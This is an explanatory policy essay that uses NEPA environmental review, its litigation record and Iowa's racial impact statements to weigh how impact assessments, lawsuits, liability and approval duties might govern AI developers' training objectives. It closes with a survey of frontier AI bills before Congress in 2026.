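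For the video company, a reviewer would need several kinds of evidence, each with its own reason for secrecy.

| Evidence | What it might show | Main reason to keep it private |
|---|---|---|
| The reward and its weights | The reward gives no weight to sleep | Rivals could copy it, and video makers could exploit it |
| Tests of rejected objectives | An objective that protected sleep worked but reduced watch time | Rivals could learn from the company's experiments |
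| Internal studies of users | Late-night viewing rose most among 13-year-olds | The data may identify users |
| Objections from staff | An engineer warned about lost sleep before launch | The engineer could face retaliation |

Without the first kind of evidence, a reviewer might not know that the value was missing. The other three help show why. If the company had tested and rejected an objective that protected sleep, it could not plausibly claim that nobody had thought of the problem. The objections might also be the only evidence of a harm that nobody had measured. For example, some of OpenAI's testers felt that the flattering version of GPT-4o was slightly off.

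Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold the exact reward formula than to withhold what it leaves out. The formula could save a rival months of work, but learning that it ignores sleep would be of little commercial use. The company could therefore publish a list of what its reward counts and show the weights only to the reviewer, who would need them to spot a listed item that counts for almost nothing.

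Outside review also creates security risks. A description of how testers got round a model's safeguards could help someone misuse it, and each outsider with access to internal systems adds an account that an attacker could steal. These are reasons to let reviewers read the most dangerous material only on the company's premises and to keep some of it out of the published review, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold a staff objection about sleep.

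A company that decides what counts as secret can also hide findings that are only embarrassing. A law could let a regulator compare the full review with the published one and overrule redactions that protected only the company's reputation. It could also require the company to mark every redaction and let the reviewer explain, as METR did, which conclusions depended on the redacted material.

Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access to documents, EconoTimes reports. For example, if METR published a test of whether a reward model favours advice to go to bed, other researchers could run it on any reward model they were allowed to query, without seeing any internal emails.

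When evidence must stay confidential, a second reviewer with the same access could write a separate verdict. Brinsa notes that METR's team was not unanimous about how fast Anthropic was improving its models. If two independent teams read the same documents and reached different conclusions, the public would learn how much the verdict depended on the reviewer, even without seeing the documents.

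## Lawsuits, delay and paperwork

A reviewer can find a fault in an assessment, but somebody has to make the author correct it. Under NEPA, judges have usually done this in response to lawsuits, although Congress did not discuss them when it passed the law.

### How the courts came to enforce NEPA

Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, trace the courts' role in enforcing NEPA to a series of cases in 1971. In the most important, *Calvert Cliffs*, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the Atomic Energy Commission's rules for licensing nuclear power plants, which let licensing boards ignore environmental effects unless someone raised them. The court wrote that Congress "did not intend the Act to be a paper tiger". From then on, judges checked closely whether an agency had followed NEPA's procedure but left the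 final choice to the agency.

In the same year, a judge in Arkansas halted work on the Gillham Dam because the Army Corps of Engineers had not studied the alternatives properly. By March 1973, opponents had filed 363 lawsuits under NEPA and judges had issued 51 injunctions ordering work to stop.

NEPA does not explicitly give anyone the right to sue. Opponents instead use the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law that lets people challenge federal decisions that harm them (Ruple and Tanana, 2020, *NEPA at 50*). A farmer beside the marsh or a conservation group with members living nearby could sue over the bypass, but someone in another state with no connection to the marsh could not.

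The judge reads the documents the agency had when it made its decision and asks whether the agency took a "hard look" at the harm. A farmer who wins gets a corrected study but no compensation, though the court may halt work on the road until the agency finishes the study.

### Why the litigation figures disagree

NEPA's supporters say that lawsuits are rare, and its critics say that they are common for the projects that matter most. Both can cite good figures because they calculate the rate of lawsuits from different totals.

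Adelman and Glicksman (2017), in *Presidential Politics and Judicial Review*, found that opponents filed fewer than 15 new cases a year in the federal trial courts over categorical exclusions, fewer than 60 over environmental assessments and a similar number over full statements. By comparison, the Council on Environmental Quality reports tens of thousands of assessments and hundreds of thousands of exclusions each year. Ruple and Tanana put the total number of reviews much lower, but still found only about one lawsuit for every 450 reviews.

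Bennon and Wilson studied 355 large energy and transport projects whose full environmental impact statements appeared between 2010 and 2018. They searched legal databases for lawsuits filed before construction and found suits against 100 of the projects, 89 of which included a claim under NEPA.

| Reviews or projects | What the study counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews, 2001–2013 | Lawsuits filed | 0.22% |
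| Categorical exclusions | Court rulings | 0.01% |
| Environmental assessments | Court rulings | 1.0% |
| Full statements | Court rulings | 16.7% |
| Large energy and transport projects with full statements | Lawsuits before construction | 28% |
| Solar projects in that group | Lawsuits before construction | 64% |

The first four rows come from Ruple and Tanana and the last two from Bennon and Wilson. A rough calculation shows that the two sets of figures are compatible. Suppose 10,000 reviews consist of 9,450 exclusions, 500 assessments and 50 full statements. At the rates in the table, courts would rule on about one exclusion, five assessments and eight full statements. Those 14 rulings equal 0.14% of all reviews, but more than half of the rulings concern the 50 projects likely to do the most harm. The share in the first row is higher than 0.14% partly because some lawsuits ended without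 a ruling.

Bennon and Wilson's 28% is higher than the 16.7% partly because they counted settled cases and suits under other laws. They also studied only energy and transport, where a single project can cost billions of dollars. The solar figure is based on just 22 projects. It is weak evidence about solar farms on private land, many of which need no federal review.

The relevant risk for an agency deciding how carefully to write a full statement is 16.7% or 28%. The one-in-450 figure mostly reflects the many reviews that nobody had any reason to challenge.

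### Who sues and who wins

Adelman and Glicksman found that environmental groups filed about 70% of the NEPA cases. Two-thirds of the cases were against five agencies, which manage federal land or protect endangered species. Roughly half were in the Ninth Circuit, the federal courts covering the far western states. The five did not include the agencies that pay for highways and approve pipelines, so most NEPA litigation has been about forests and public land rather than roads like the bypass.

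Agencies usually win these lawsuits. Ruple and Tanana counted 832 judgments for the government and 226 orders to redo a study between 2001 and 2013, a government success rate of 79%. The government won completely in 76% of appeals decided from 2009 to 2018. It did less well in disputes over whether a full statement was adequate, winning 58% of them between 2005 and 2013.

The outcome of a lawsuit also depended on who was president and which party had appointed the judge. Under George W. Bush, challengers won 48% of trial court cases before judges appointed by Democrats and 31% before judges appointed by Republicans. Under Barack Obama, the figures fell to 24% and 14%. Obama's agencies may have written better studies or approved less harmful projects, but the gap between the two groups of judges suggests that an agency could not rely on the quality of its study alone to win in court.

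Cases took 23 months on average in the trial court, and an appeal added about nine months. An agency that wins after 32 months may by then have lost its contractor or the governor who supported the road.

### Writing for the judge

Judges usually defer to an agency's scientific conclusions but are much stricter when a study leaves out a harm or an alternative altogether. Bennon and Wilson describe how opponents look for subjects a draft does not cover, while the agency tries to cover everything they might raise, a practice known as "litigation-proofing".

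Suppose someone comments that the bypass might disturb a rare moth. Two pages about the moth would cost the agency $3,000. If leaving them out creates a 2% chance of losing a lawsuit, and a loss would cost $5 million in delays, the omission has an expected cost of $100,000. The agency therefore adds the pages even if its biologist is sure that the moth is safe. It does the same for dozens of other minor subjects, such as street lighting, so the harm to the marsh's role in holding back floods ends up on page 412, where few readers will find it.

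Courts let an agency admit in a full impact statement that a road will ruin a marsh and still build the road. In an environmental assessment, the same admission would force the agency to write a full statement. Agencies are therefore more tempted to play down harm in the assessment, which is shorter and far more common.

Some evidence suggests that agencies write defensively. Bennon and Wilson cite research that found Army Corps of Engineers staff spent more than twice as much effort on statements for controversial projects as on others. The extra effort could be worthwhile, since controversial projects may do more harm. A 2010 survey of Forest Service officials found a practice that is harder to defend. When deciding whether a project needed a full statement, officials often ranked the likelihood of a lawsuit, public controversy and political attention above the probable environmental effects.

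Solar projects spent an average of 2.4 years in review and opponents sued over 64% of them, while new highways spent 9.6 years in review and opponents sued over 26%. Bennon and Wilson suggest that private developers, who have their own money at stake, accept the risk of a lawsuit to get an answer quickly, while public agencies keep revising. An earlier study by Ruple and Kayla Race found a similar pattern across agencies but concluded that rushing a review may invite a lawsuit. Neither comparison is conclusive, because highways and solar farms differ in many other ways.

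### Longer statements and the 2023 limits

In the summer of 1971, around the time of the *Calvert Cliffs* ruling, state highway departments drafted 423 impact statements. Most had fewer than 15 pages. Between 2013 and 2018, final statements from all agencies averaged 661 pages, plus 1,042 pages of appendices. The 1978 rules had recommended no more than 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects, so agencies were far exceeding the recommended length long before Congress intervened.

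The Council on Environmental Quality also measured the time from first public notice to final decision for 1,161 statements between 2010 and 2017. The median was 3.6 years. The mean was higher, at 4.5 years, because a few statements took much longer than the rest. On average, agencies spent 2.6 years producing a draft, 1.4 years turning it into a final statement and 0.4 years reaching a decision. Most of the time therefore passed before the public could comment on a draft.

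In 2023 Congress wrote the limits of 150 and 300 pages into NEPA itself. It gave agencies one year to finish an environmental assessment and two years for a full statement, and let a project's sponsor go to court if the agency missed the deadline. At least three-quarters of the statements from 2010 to 2017 would have missed the two-year deadline.

Shorter or faster statements since 2023 would not necessarily mean less work or delay. Appendices do not count towards the page limit, so an agency can move a chapter on fish into an appendix. It can also do more of its research before the official starting date. The number of statements had already fallen from 616 in 2004 to 315 in 2019, counting drafts and final versions separately. If agencies now write full statements only for their most difficult projects, the average time can rise even though no project takes longer.

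### How much of the delay comes from NEPA

The time a project spends in review can be longer than the delay the review causes. Suppose the study for the bypass takes three years and a separate wetland permit, processed at the same time, takes two and a half, while the state cannot raise its share of the money until the fourth year. Abolishing the study would not open the road any sooner. If the money were available from the start, abolishing the study would save six months, because the state would still have to wait for the permit.

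Ruple and Tanana argue that people often blame NEPA for delays of this kind. Agencies use the NEPA process to coordinate work that other laws require, such as protecting endangered species, so the length of a NEPA review includes time spent on that work. They cite a 2012 Congressional Research Service report that found highway delays had more to do with funding, local priorities, local opposition and late changes to a project. But some local opponents use NEPA to cause delay, so local opposition and NEPA are not entirely separate causes.

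A lack of staff can also cause delays. The Forest Service reported that it delayed projects in nine states in 2012 or 2013 because it moved resources to fighting wildfires. Between 1998 and 2015, it lost 39% of the staff who managed the national forests. A stricter deadline would not replace them, and might lead to a thinner study that is easier to challenge.

Federal courts disagreed about whether officials had to carry out a NEPA review before designating critical habitat, the areas that an endangered species needs. As a result, officials did the review in one group of western and central states but not elsewhere, which allows a more direct test of whether review causes delay. Ruple and two colleagues compared the rules for 643 species and found that rules with a NEPA review took over three months less to complete. Better coordination may be the reason, but the species and regions also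 differed. Designating habitat is also much simpler than building a highway, so the result may not apply to larger projects.

Much of the delay comes after the study. Only 47% of the projects Bennon and Wilson tracked were complete by autumn 2022, at least four years after the projects' final statements. Another 24% were under construction, 16% were still in planning and 14% had been cancelled. Projects that opponents had sued over were cancelled more often. The lawsuits may have caused some of these cancellations, but weak or unpopular projects are also more likely to attract lawsuits.

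### Whether the lawsuits are worth their cost

The direct cost of a study is small compared with the cost of a major project. The Department of Energy reported that a full statement cost an average of $5.8 million between 2003 and 2012, with a few that cost over $10 million raising the average. Critics mainly object to what agencies and developers do to avoid being sued.

Critics can point to Boston's "Big Dig", which moved a highway underground. To avoid environmental lawsuits, its planners signed more than 1,500 agreements to reduce or make up for the project's effects, which accounted for half its total cost. In Los Angeles, a lawsuit halted the Century Freeway in 1972, and the state settled in 1979 on terms that included about $300 million of new housing. The freeway's original budget was $500 million, but it had cost about $2.2 billion when it opened in 1993. Not all of this was waste,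 since the settlement gave people homes, and high inflation would have raised the price of any road built over those two decades.

Lawsuits can also harm the environment. A court considers whether an agency properly studied the harm the challenger alleges, such as damage to tortoise habitat from a solar farm. It does not weigh that harm against the emissions from the gas plant that would run in the solar farm's place. People who live near a project have a strong reason to sue, while those who would benefit from cleaner air are scattered and may never hear of the case.

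Defenders reply that without the threat of a lawsuit, agencies would stop taking the studies seriously. The 15-page highway statements of 1971 give some idea of what agencies wrote before they expected judges to read them closely. Adelman and Glicksman argue that lawsuits have been essential with agencies whose main mission is development. They also found that environmental groups won more often than other challengers. This is some evidence that the groups didn't sue mainly to cause delay, though a group that wants delay can also choose cases it is likely to win.

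The rarity of lawsuits does not settle the argument either. Opponents might rarely sue because the studies are good, because agencies have spent years making them able to withstand lawsuits, or because agencies have dropped the projects most likely to be challenged. Bennon and Wilson conclude that nobody can add up all of NEPA's costs and benefits. They would keep judicial review but have Congress define more clearly which choices belong to the agency.

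### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

In the *Seven County* railway case, the Supreme Court told lower courts to give agencies "substantial deference". It blamed earlier court decisions for encouraging "litigation-averse agencies" to take more time and write ever longer statements.

The White House Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the repeal of the government-wide rules final on 8 January 2026. President Trump had revoked the 1977 order on which the rules relied, and the council concluded that it might have no power to bind other agencies without that order. It had received 108,385 submissions, about 457 of them unique comments, and made no changes. The agencies' own procedures may require less than the old rules did, which would give challengers fewer grounds to sue.

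Congress went further with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the House approved by 249 votes to 176 on 1 December 2026, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*. The White House announced the signing two days later in *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) reports that opponents of energy projects now have 150 days to sue, instead of several years. The law also sets deadlines of one and two years for environmental reviews, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026).

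House Democratic leaders said the bill "eliminates judicial review", which seems too strong for energy projects, since a 150-day deadline to sue would be pointless if nobody could sue. But the deadline will be harder on the farmer than on a national environmental group, which can have a lawyer and a hydrologist ready when the statement appears. The farmer would have to find both, and get through a statement and appendices that together averaged 1,700 pages in the years before page limits.

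The House had also passed the SPEED Act. In a debate printed in the Congressional Record, Representative Diana DeGette objected that the bill would stop agencies from considering new science, even from a project's own sponsor. Such a rule would make reviews more predictable, but it would also force agencies to ignore harms they learned of late.

It is too early to know how these changes will affect the quality of impact statements, but the earlier example suggests that greater deference could lead agencies to cut expensive fieldwork before cheap padding. Suppose deference lowers the chance of losing in court over an omitted subject from 2% to 0.5%, so that the expected cost of an omission falls from $100,000 to $25,000. The agency would still spend $3,000 to add two pages on moths, but it would no longer spend $50,000 on a proper survey of the herons.

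### Who can enforce an AI assessment

Froomkin and the AI Now Institute both wanted people to be able to go to court over a poor assessment. Few AI laws allow this. Colorado's 2024 law left enforcement to the state's attorney general, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do the same. Under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, organisations will have to notify a national authority of their results. People can complain to the authority, but the article gives them no right to have a judge examine the assessment. In New York City, a job applicant can complain to the department whose enforcement the state auditors criticised.

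People can still sue over some of the harm itself, for example under discrimination law, but they have to know that an automated system affected them and prove that it caused the harm. A suit over the assessment would be easier to bring, because the missing chapter would be enough evidence.

Who enforces an assessment also affects how honest it is likely to be. Suppose the video company's staff suspect that rewarding watch time will make teenagers sleep less, and have to decide what to write in the assessment.

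If users could challenge the assessment in court, as under NEPA, the company would have a strong reason to mention sleep, since an omission could lose it the case. But it would have little reason to make the point clearly. Its lawyers might list sleep among 200 possible harms, with a paragraph on each.

Timing would also be a problem. An average NEPA case takes 23 months, and in that time a company that updated its model every five hours would release more than 3,000 versions. If the judge let the system run during the case, the ruling might concern a product that no longer existed. If the judge suspended it until the ruling, even a weak lawsuit could ruin the company, and its lawyers would write assessments more defensively than any highway agency does. A narrower right to sue would work better. The judge would decide only whether the company had published an assessment and addressed every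 harm that commenters raised, and could order it to fill any gap within a few weeks.

Unlike a judge in a single case, a regulator can ask for the figures behind a vague sentence, read confidential tests and tell a company to cut a 200-paragraph assessment to the five paragraphs that matter. Because it sees many launches, it can also learn which companies' forecasts tend to be right. If the regulator fined a company for a harm it had admitted, the company's next assessment would probably be less frank. Honesty would be the safer choice if the regulator punished only harms that the company had hidden or failed to look for. All of this depends on the regulator having the staff and the will to check.

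Liability makes the company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it the most direct reason to protect teenagers' sleep. But it can discourage the company from writing anything down. Suppose families could win $100 million in damages, and their chance of winning is 10% if no document shows that the company knew of the problem, but 40% if it has written a frank assessment. An honest assessment then adds $30 million to the company's expected costs.

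If protecting sleep would cost $5 million in lost advertising, the company should study the problem and fix it, because doing nothing has an expected cost of $10 million. If the fix would cost $50 million, the cheapest choice is to avoid studying the problem. Liability therefore works worst for harms that are expensive to prevent, which a company is also most likely to leave out of its objective.

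A law could stop families from using the assessment as evidence. Honest disclosure would then cost the company little, but injured people would have a weaker case. The alternative is to punish concealment. In this example, the expected penalty would have to exceed $30 million. If investigators had a one in five chance of discovering the concealment, the fine would need to exceed $150 million. Better access to internal research, or protection for employees who report a hidden study, would raise the chance of discovery and allow a smaller fine.

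## Whether the assessment changes the decision

A lawsuit can force the highway agency to write a better study of the marsh, but not to spare it. The Supreme Court settled this in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort on national forest land in Washington State that opponents feared would harm a herd of mule deer. The Court ruled that once the Forest Service had studied the harm properly, it could decide that the skiing was worth more, even if it expected to lose the entire herd. The study had to discuss ways to protect the deer, but the Forest Service did not need a finished plan for carrying them out.

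Lawyers call this duty procedural because it governs the steps an agency takes before it decides. A substantive duty governs the decision itself, for example by forbidding a road that would fill too much wetland.

*The National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a study by the Council on Environmental Quality, describes a case in which Connecticut's transportation department faced both kinds of duty. In 1973 the department began a NEPA study of a 12-mile expressway. The study took 12 years, and the department still preferred the expressway. It then asked the Army Corps of Engineers for a permit to fill 77 acres of wetland. The Corps refused in 1989 because the road would seriously damage the wetlands, the state had no plan to make up for the loss, and widening the existing highway would do less harm. The state then decided to restart its NEPA study.

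The Corps may have relied on the state's own study when it compared the expressway with the wider highway. But the permit requirement stopped the expressway, 16 years after the work began. Most harms are not covered by such a requirement, so any change has to come from the people running the project.

### Changes before anyone publishes a study

Gerrard describes two ways in which NEPA can change a project without a court or a permit. Designers can learn of a problem early enough to avoid it cheaply, or the sponsor can reduce a harm just enough that a full environmental impact statement isn't required, as with the viaduct.

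The threshold for requiring a full statement does most to reduce harm from projects just above it and least from the most harmful ones. Suppose the highway agency treats the loss of more than 5 hectares of marsh as significant, and a full statement would cost the state $5 million in fees and delay. If the road would destroy 8 hectares, the state will pay up to $5 million to reduce the loss to 5, but it gains nothing more by reducing it to 1. If the road would destroy 40 hectares, reducing the loss to 5 would probably cost far more than $5 million, so the state writes the full statement, and the threshold gives it no reason to save a few hectares.

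The law professor Daniel Mandelker (2010), in a review also called *The National Environmental Policy Act*, describes the mitigated finding as the usual strategy for complying with NEPA. Courts had approved it, although at that time neither the statute nor the 1978 rules specifically provided for it. Mandelker repeats a claim that agencies use it 90% of the time. If that is roughly right, most of NEPA's effect on projects comes from promises in short documents that few outsiders read.

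Early warnings can also save money. In 1992 Pennsylvania's transportation department brought environmental agencies into the planning of three highways from the start. The Council on Environmental Quality credits this with saving $119 million, or 10–13% of construction costs, and with cutting approval time by nearly 70% from an average of 5.6 years. The council presents these figures as a success story and doesn't report how much wetland the highways destroyed, so they don't show whether early coordination also reduced environmental damage.

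Even the earliest NEPA study may come after the most important choice. Mandelker describes a long-range transport plan for Atlanta that made road projects eligible for federal money. A federal agency had reviewed and approved the plan, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1979 that NEPA did not apply to it. Congress later exempted all federal decisions on state and regional transport plans from NEPA. Regional planners could therefore decide that the town will get a bypass before anyone has to study its effects on the marsh.

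### What studies of NEPA's results have found

In a 1997 study, the Council on Environmental Quality called NEPA a success because it had made agencies look hard at the consequences of their actions and had brought the public into their decisions. The council also found that reviews often began too late, after agencies had ruled out the alternatives. Many officials who managed NEPA work said their agencies still treated the impact statement as a compliance exercise. The council concluded that agencies had spent millions of dollars on documents that had little effect on decisions.

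All of this rests on the opinions of people who worked with NEPA, including its critics, and the council deliberately looked harder for weaknesses than strengths. The council's best example of a changed decision comes from James Watkins, a former energy secretary. In 1992 Watkins told a congressional committee that he had been pressed to choose a technology for producing tritium, a radioactive gas used in nuclear weapons. He thanked God for NEPA because, he said, without it he might have had to accept a technology that was wrong for the country. Few officials say so plainly that a review changed what they did. But Watkins was describing his own decision after the event, and that decision was to postpone the choice.

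Mandelker found that most studies of NEPA credit it with a moderately positive effect. He considered Taylor's study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service the most careful. But Cashmore and colleagues (2004), reviewing research on environmental assessment more broadly, judged that assessment had so far delivered less in practice than it offered in theory.

Better assessment reports do not necessarily lead to more changes to projects. Barker and Wood's *An evaluation of EIA system performance in eight EU countries* (1999) examined reports from the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain and five other countries. The share of satisfactory reports rose from 50% in 1990–1991 to 71% in 1994–1996. Assessments led to several project modifications, but the number and importance of these modifications showed no clear trend. Perhaps the people who wrote the weaker reports had already told developers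 about the main problems, or developers paid no more attention to a good report than to a poor one.

*Toward NEPA performance* (Emerson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2022) compares two American studies that tried to measure directly how assessment affects decisions. In 1993, Ginger and Mohai examined several hundred impact statements on proposed wilderness areas and found that the NEPA process had a limited effect. In 2016, Ruple and Capone examined 16 statements on oil and gas projects and found that the expected harm fell substantially between the draft and the final version.

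Who made the decision may explain the difference. Congress makes the final decision on wilderness areas, whereas the agency that writes an oil and gas statement also decides on the project, so it can act on what it learns. The second study is also small and has no comparison group. A company might have cut its drilling plans between the draft and the final statement because oil prices had fallen. An agency could also have made the plan in its draft more harmful than necessary so that it could make concessions later.

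In *Effectiveness in NEPA decision making* (2019), Emerson and Baldwin wrote that researchers understood little about what thousands of reviews had achieved. Three years later, Emerson and colleagues still found large gaps in the research on whether, when and how assessments shape decisions. Most studies relied on practitioners' opinions or examined at most about two dozen impact statements. Although practitioners make their living from the process, and so have a stake in it, the studies found that they consistently valued it.

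### Projects that leave no record

Even a large study of impact statements would miss the roads that developers moved or dropped before anyone wrote a draft.

Suppose a state plans 100 roads that would each destroy 10 hectares of marsh. Because the law requires a study, the state drops 10 roads at once and moves another 30 to less harmful routes before it drafts the studies. It makes small changes to the other 60 after the public comments.

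| Group of roads | Number | Marsh lost without the law | Marsh lost in the drafts | Marsh lost in the final statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped early | 10 | 100 ha | No draft | No statement |
| Moved early | 30 | 300 ha | 120 ha | 120 ha |
| Changed after comments | 60 | 600 ha | 600 ha | 540 ha |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 ha | 720 ha | 660 ha |

NEPA has reduced the loss by 34%. A researcher who compared the drafts with the final statements would see the loss fall from 720 to 660 hectares, about 8%, and might conclude that NEPA did very little. Asking the developers about the missing roads would not solve the problem, because they might blame NEPA for roads they would have dropped anyway for lack of money.

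A better test would compare similar projects with and without an assessment. The study of protected habitats described earlier made such a comparison, but it measured how long the work took, not whether the habitats were better off.

Such a test would be easier for AI than for roads. A regulator could phase in a new duty by lottery, so that half of the companies covered had to assess their objectives a year before the rest, and then compare the objectives the two groups used. Every company would also have to record and date its initial objective before starting any assessment, because otherwise the early changes would again be missed.

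### Iowa's racial impact statements

A criminal justice bill resembles an AI objective more closely than a road does. A bill that lengthens a prison sentence has a purpose, such as deterring kidnappers, and its sponsors may not consider how many more Black people than White people it will send to prison. Avoiding that disparity is an omitted value, even if nobody intends the disparity.

In 2008 Iowa became the first state to require a statement of a bill's effects on minorities, after a report ranked it worst in the country for racial disparity in imprisonment, as Nielson (2023) recounts in *The Slow Race*. Legislative analysts use data on arrests, convictions, sentences and prisoners to estimate the effects of each proposed new crime or tougher penalty. As under NEPA, the duty is procedural, so legislators can pass the bill despite the predicted harm. But the analysts who write the statement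 are not the bill's sponsors, so they lack one of the main reasons to play down that harm.

The Associated Press' *1st racial-impact law seen as having modest effect in Iowa* reviewed 61 statements issued between 2009 and early 2015.

| Analysts' rating of the bill | Bills | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disproportionate effect on minorities | 26 | 6 | 23% |
| No effect or a positive effect | 35 | 14 | 40% |

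If bills with an adverse statement had passed as often as the others, about ten would have become law instead of six. But the numbers are small, and a gap at least this wide would occur by chance nearly one time in five even if the statements made no difference.

The two groups of bills also differed in other ways. A bill that sends more people to prison usually costs the state more, so some legislators may have voted against it because of the cost. The Associated Press notes that lobbying matters as well. In an earlier study of Iowa, whose figures the Maine Legislature published, four of the five bills with a negative statement passed in 2011, but only one of seven did in 2013. The requirement was the same in both years, so something else must have caused much of the difference. The count also leaves out any bill that a legislator never filed for fear of a bad statement, which is the same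 problem as the missing roads.

One bill shows more clearly how a statement might work. It would have extended the crime of interfering with officials to cover resisting jail guards. Police, prison officers and local governments supported it, and at first it seemed uncontroversial. Analysts then warned that about 35% of the people who committed the new crime would probably be from minorities, in a state that was 88% White, and the bill died in committee. The warning came before the vote, and legislators could understand it in a few seconds.

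A senior analyst admitted that the analysts were sometimes "kind of guessing" their figures from similar crimes. Chip Baltimore, the Republican who then chaired the House judiciary committee, thought the statements had little value because they left out the causes of the disparity. He also said that the statements gave political cover to legislators who opposed a bill for other reasons. That cover would still affect the outcome if those legislators would otherwise have kept quiet.

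People close to the law disagreed about whether anyone paid attention to the statements. Wayne Ford, the former legislator who wrote the law, told the Associated Press in 2015 that it had already made a difference. But that same year he asked an Iowa lobbyist whether anyone was paying attention, and the lobbyist said no, according to Bleeding Heartland's *Minority impact statements in Iowa* (2020). House Republicans also brought a policing bill and a 33-page amendment to the floor before the statement was ready, according to Bleeding Heartland's *Policing bill would worsen Iowa's justice system disparities*. Analysts later found that Black Iowans were disproportionately convicted of seven of the nine crimes in the bill.

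Axios' *How racial impact statements improved Iowa prison rates* (2024) reports that Black people in Iowa were 13.6 times as likely as White people to be in prison in 2007 and 9.3 times as likely by 2019. Racial impact statements can hardly explain a fall of almost a third, because they apply only to new bills and the counts suggest that they stopped about four at most in the first six years. Bleeding Heartland's *Impact before implementation* accepts that no single law explains the change but argues that such analysis made policymakers more attentive to the long-term results of sentencing. More than ten states now have a similar law.

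### Four duties for an AI developer

A law on AI could require only disclosure, as Iowa's does, or it could require more. Suppose the video company is choosing between two new objectives. One would earn it an extra $40 million a year and reduce teenagers' sleep by 8 minutes a night. The other would earn it an extra $30 million a year and reduce their sleep by 2 minutes a night.

| Duty | What the company must do | What it would probably choose |
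|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Publish the forecast for each objective | The more profitable objective, unless bad publicity would cost it over $10 million a year |
| Justify | Also explain why the extra $10 million is worth 6 more minutes of lost sleep | The more profitable objective, unless somebody can reject the explanation |
| Reduce | Keep the loss to 5 minutes or less | The gentler objective |
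| Obtain approval | Wait for a regulator's permission | Whichever objective the regulator allows |

Disclosure is the easiest duty to pass into law and the easiest for companies to accept. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Sonia Katyal proposed that companies write impact statements themselves, partly because legislators were so reluctant to regulate AI. A coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) made the main argument against requiring only disclosure in a September letter to Senate leaders. It wrote that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards set by the government rather than by companies. In the example, the coalition would be right if public concern about sleep cost the company less than $10 million.

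A duty to justify makes the company compare the two objectives and write down its reasons, which may embarrass it later. But a company with good lawyers can produce a justification for almost any decision, so the duty constrains the company only if a judge or regulator can reject bad reasons. Someone then has to decide how many minutes of a teenager's lost sleep $10 million would justify.

The EU's Digital Services Act makes large platforms reduce certain risks. Such a duty changes the objective in the example without requiring a regulator to approve every launch. However, the company has no reason to improve once the loss is below 5 minutes. A limit can also rule out a worthwhile trade-off, such as an emergency alert service that wakes people up.

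Requiring approval gives the regulator the most control, but it delays harmless systems along with harmful ones. If a review took 90 days, the company would lose about $7.4 million even under the gentler objective. Officials also have reason to be too cautious, because the public will blame them for a harm they allowed but will rarely notice a benefit they delayed.

Stronger regulatory powers can also make companies less honest in their assessments. A company that only has to disclose a forecast of 8 minutes loses little by being frank. If the same forecast would block the launch, the company's staff have a strong reason to look for a method that gives 4 minutes. A regulator that can refuse approval therefore needs test results that do not come from the company.

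### The proposals before Congress

In December 2026 members of Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three therefore go beyond NEPA, but they differ in what a developer would have to do before releasing a model.

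| Proposal | Who tests the models | What stands between a model and its release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The developer needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |

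The FRONTIER Act is closest to a duty to disclose, with a power to block in reserve. The original version, introduced in July, required audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, wanted oversight that would not undermine American innovation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan leads the revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. When the two released an earlier draft in June, one safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.

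The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to obtain approval before releasing a model. This requirement matters most when the regulator is short of staff or information. If the regulator has not finished its tests by the planned release date, the developer has to wait. Under a law that only lets the government block a model, the developer can go ahead unless officials already have enough evidence to stop it. Connecticut could not fill its wetlands because it needed a permit. If the Corps had instead had to prove within a few weeks that the expressway was harmful, the road might exist today. But a slow licensing office could also hold up a safe model for months without having to explain why.

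The SAFE AI draft combines a duty to reduce risk with a power to stop a release. Developers would have to meet government safety standards, and evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators inside the companies would run their own tests, which partly addresses the problem of dishonest assessments, but they would still depend on the company to tell them which models exist and what their training rewards. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which could discourage staff from writing down what they suspect.

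*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a proposal that includes civil penalties and an emergency power for cases of serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would apply almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. A developer that released a major model every three months could release six in that time.

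None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, but earlier drafts would have. The June draft would have suspended state laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would have overridden state rules and given Washington the power to block models. Supporters of a single national standard argue that differing state laws make compliance needlessly hard. The case for allowing stronger state laws is strongest for harms that Congress has not considered, because a state could still require a company to reduce them.

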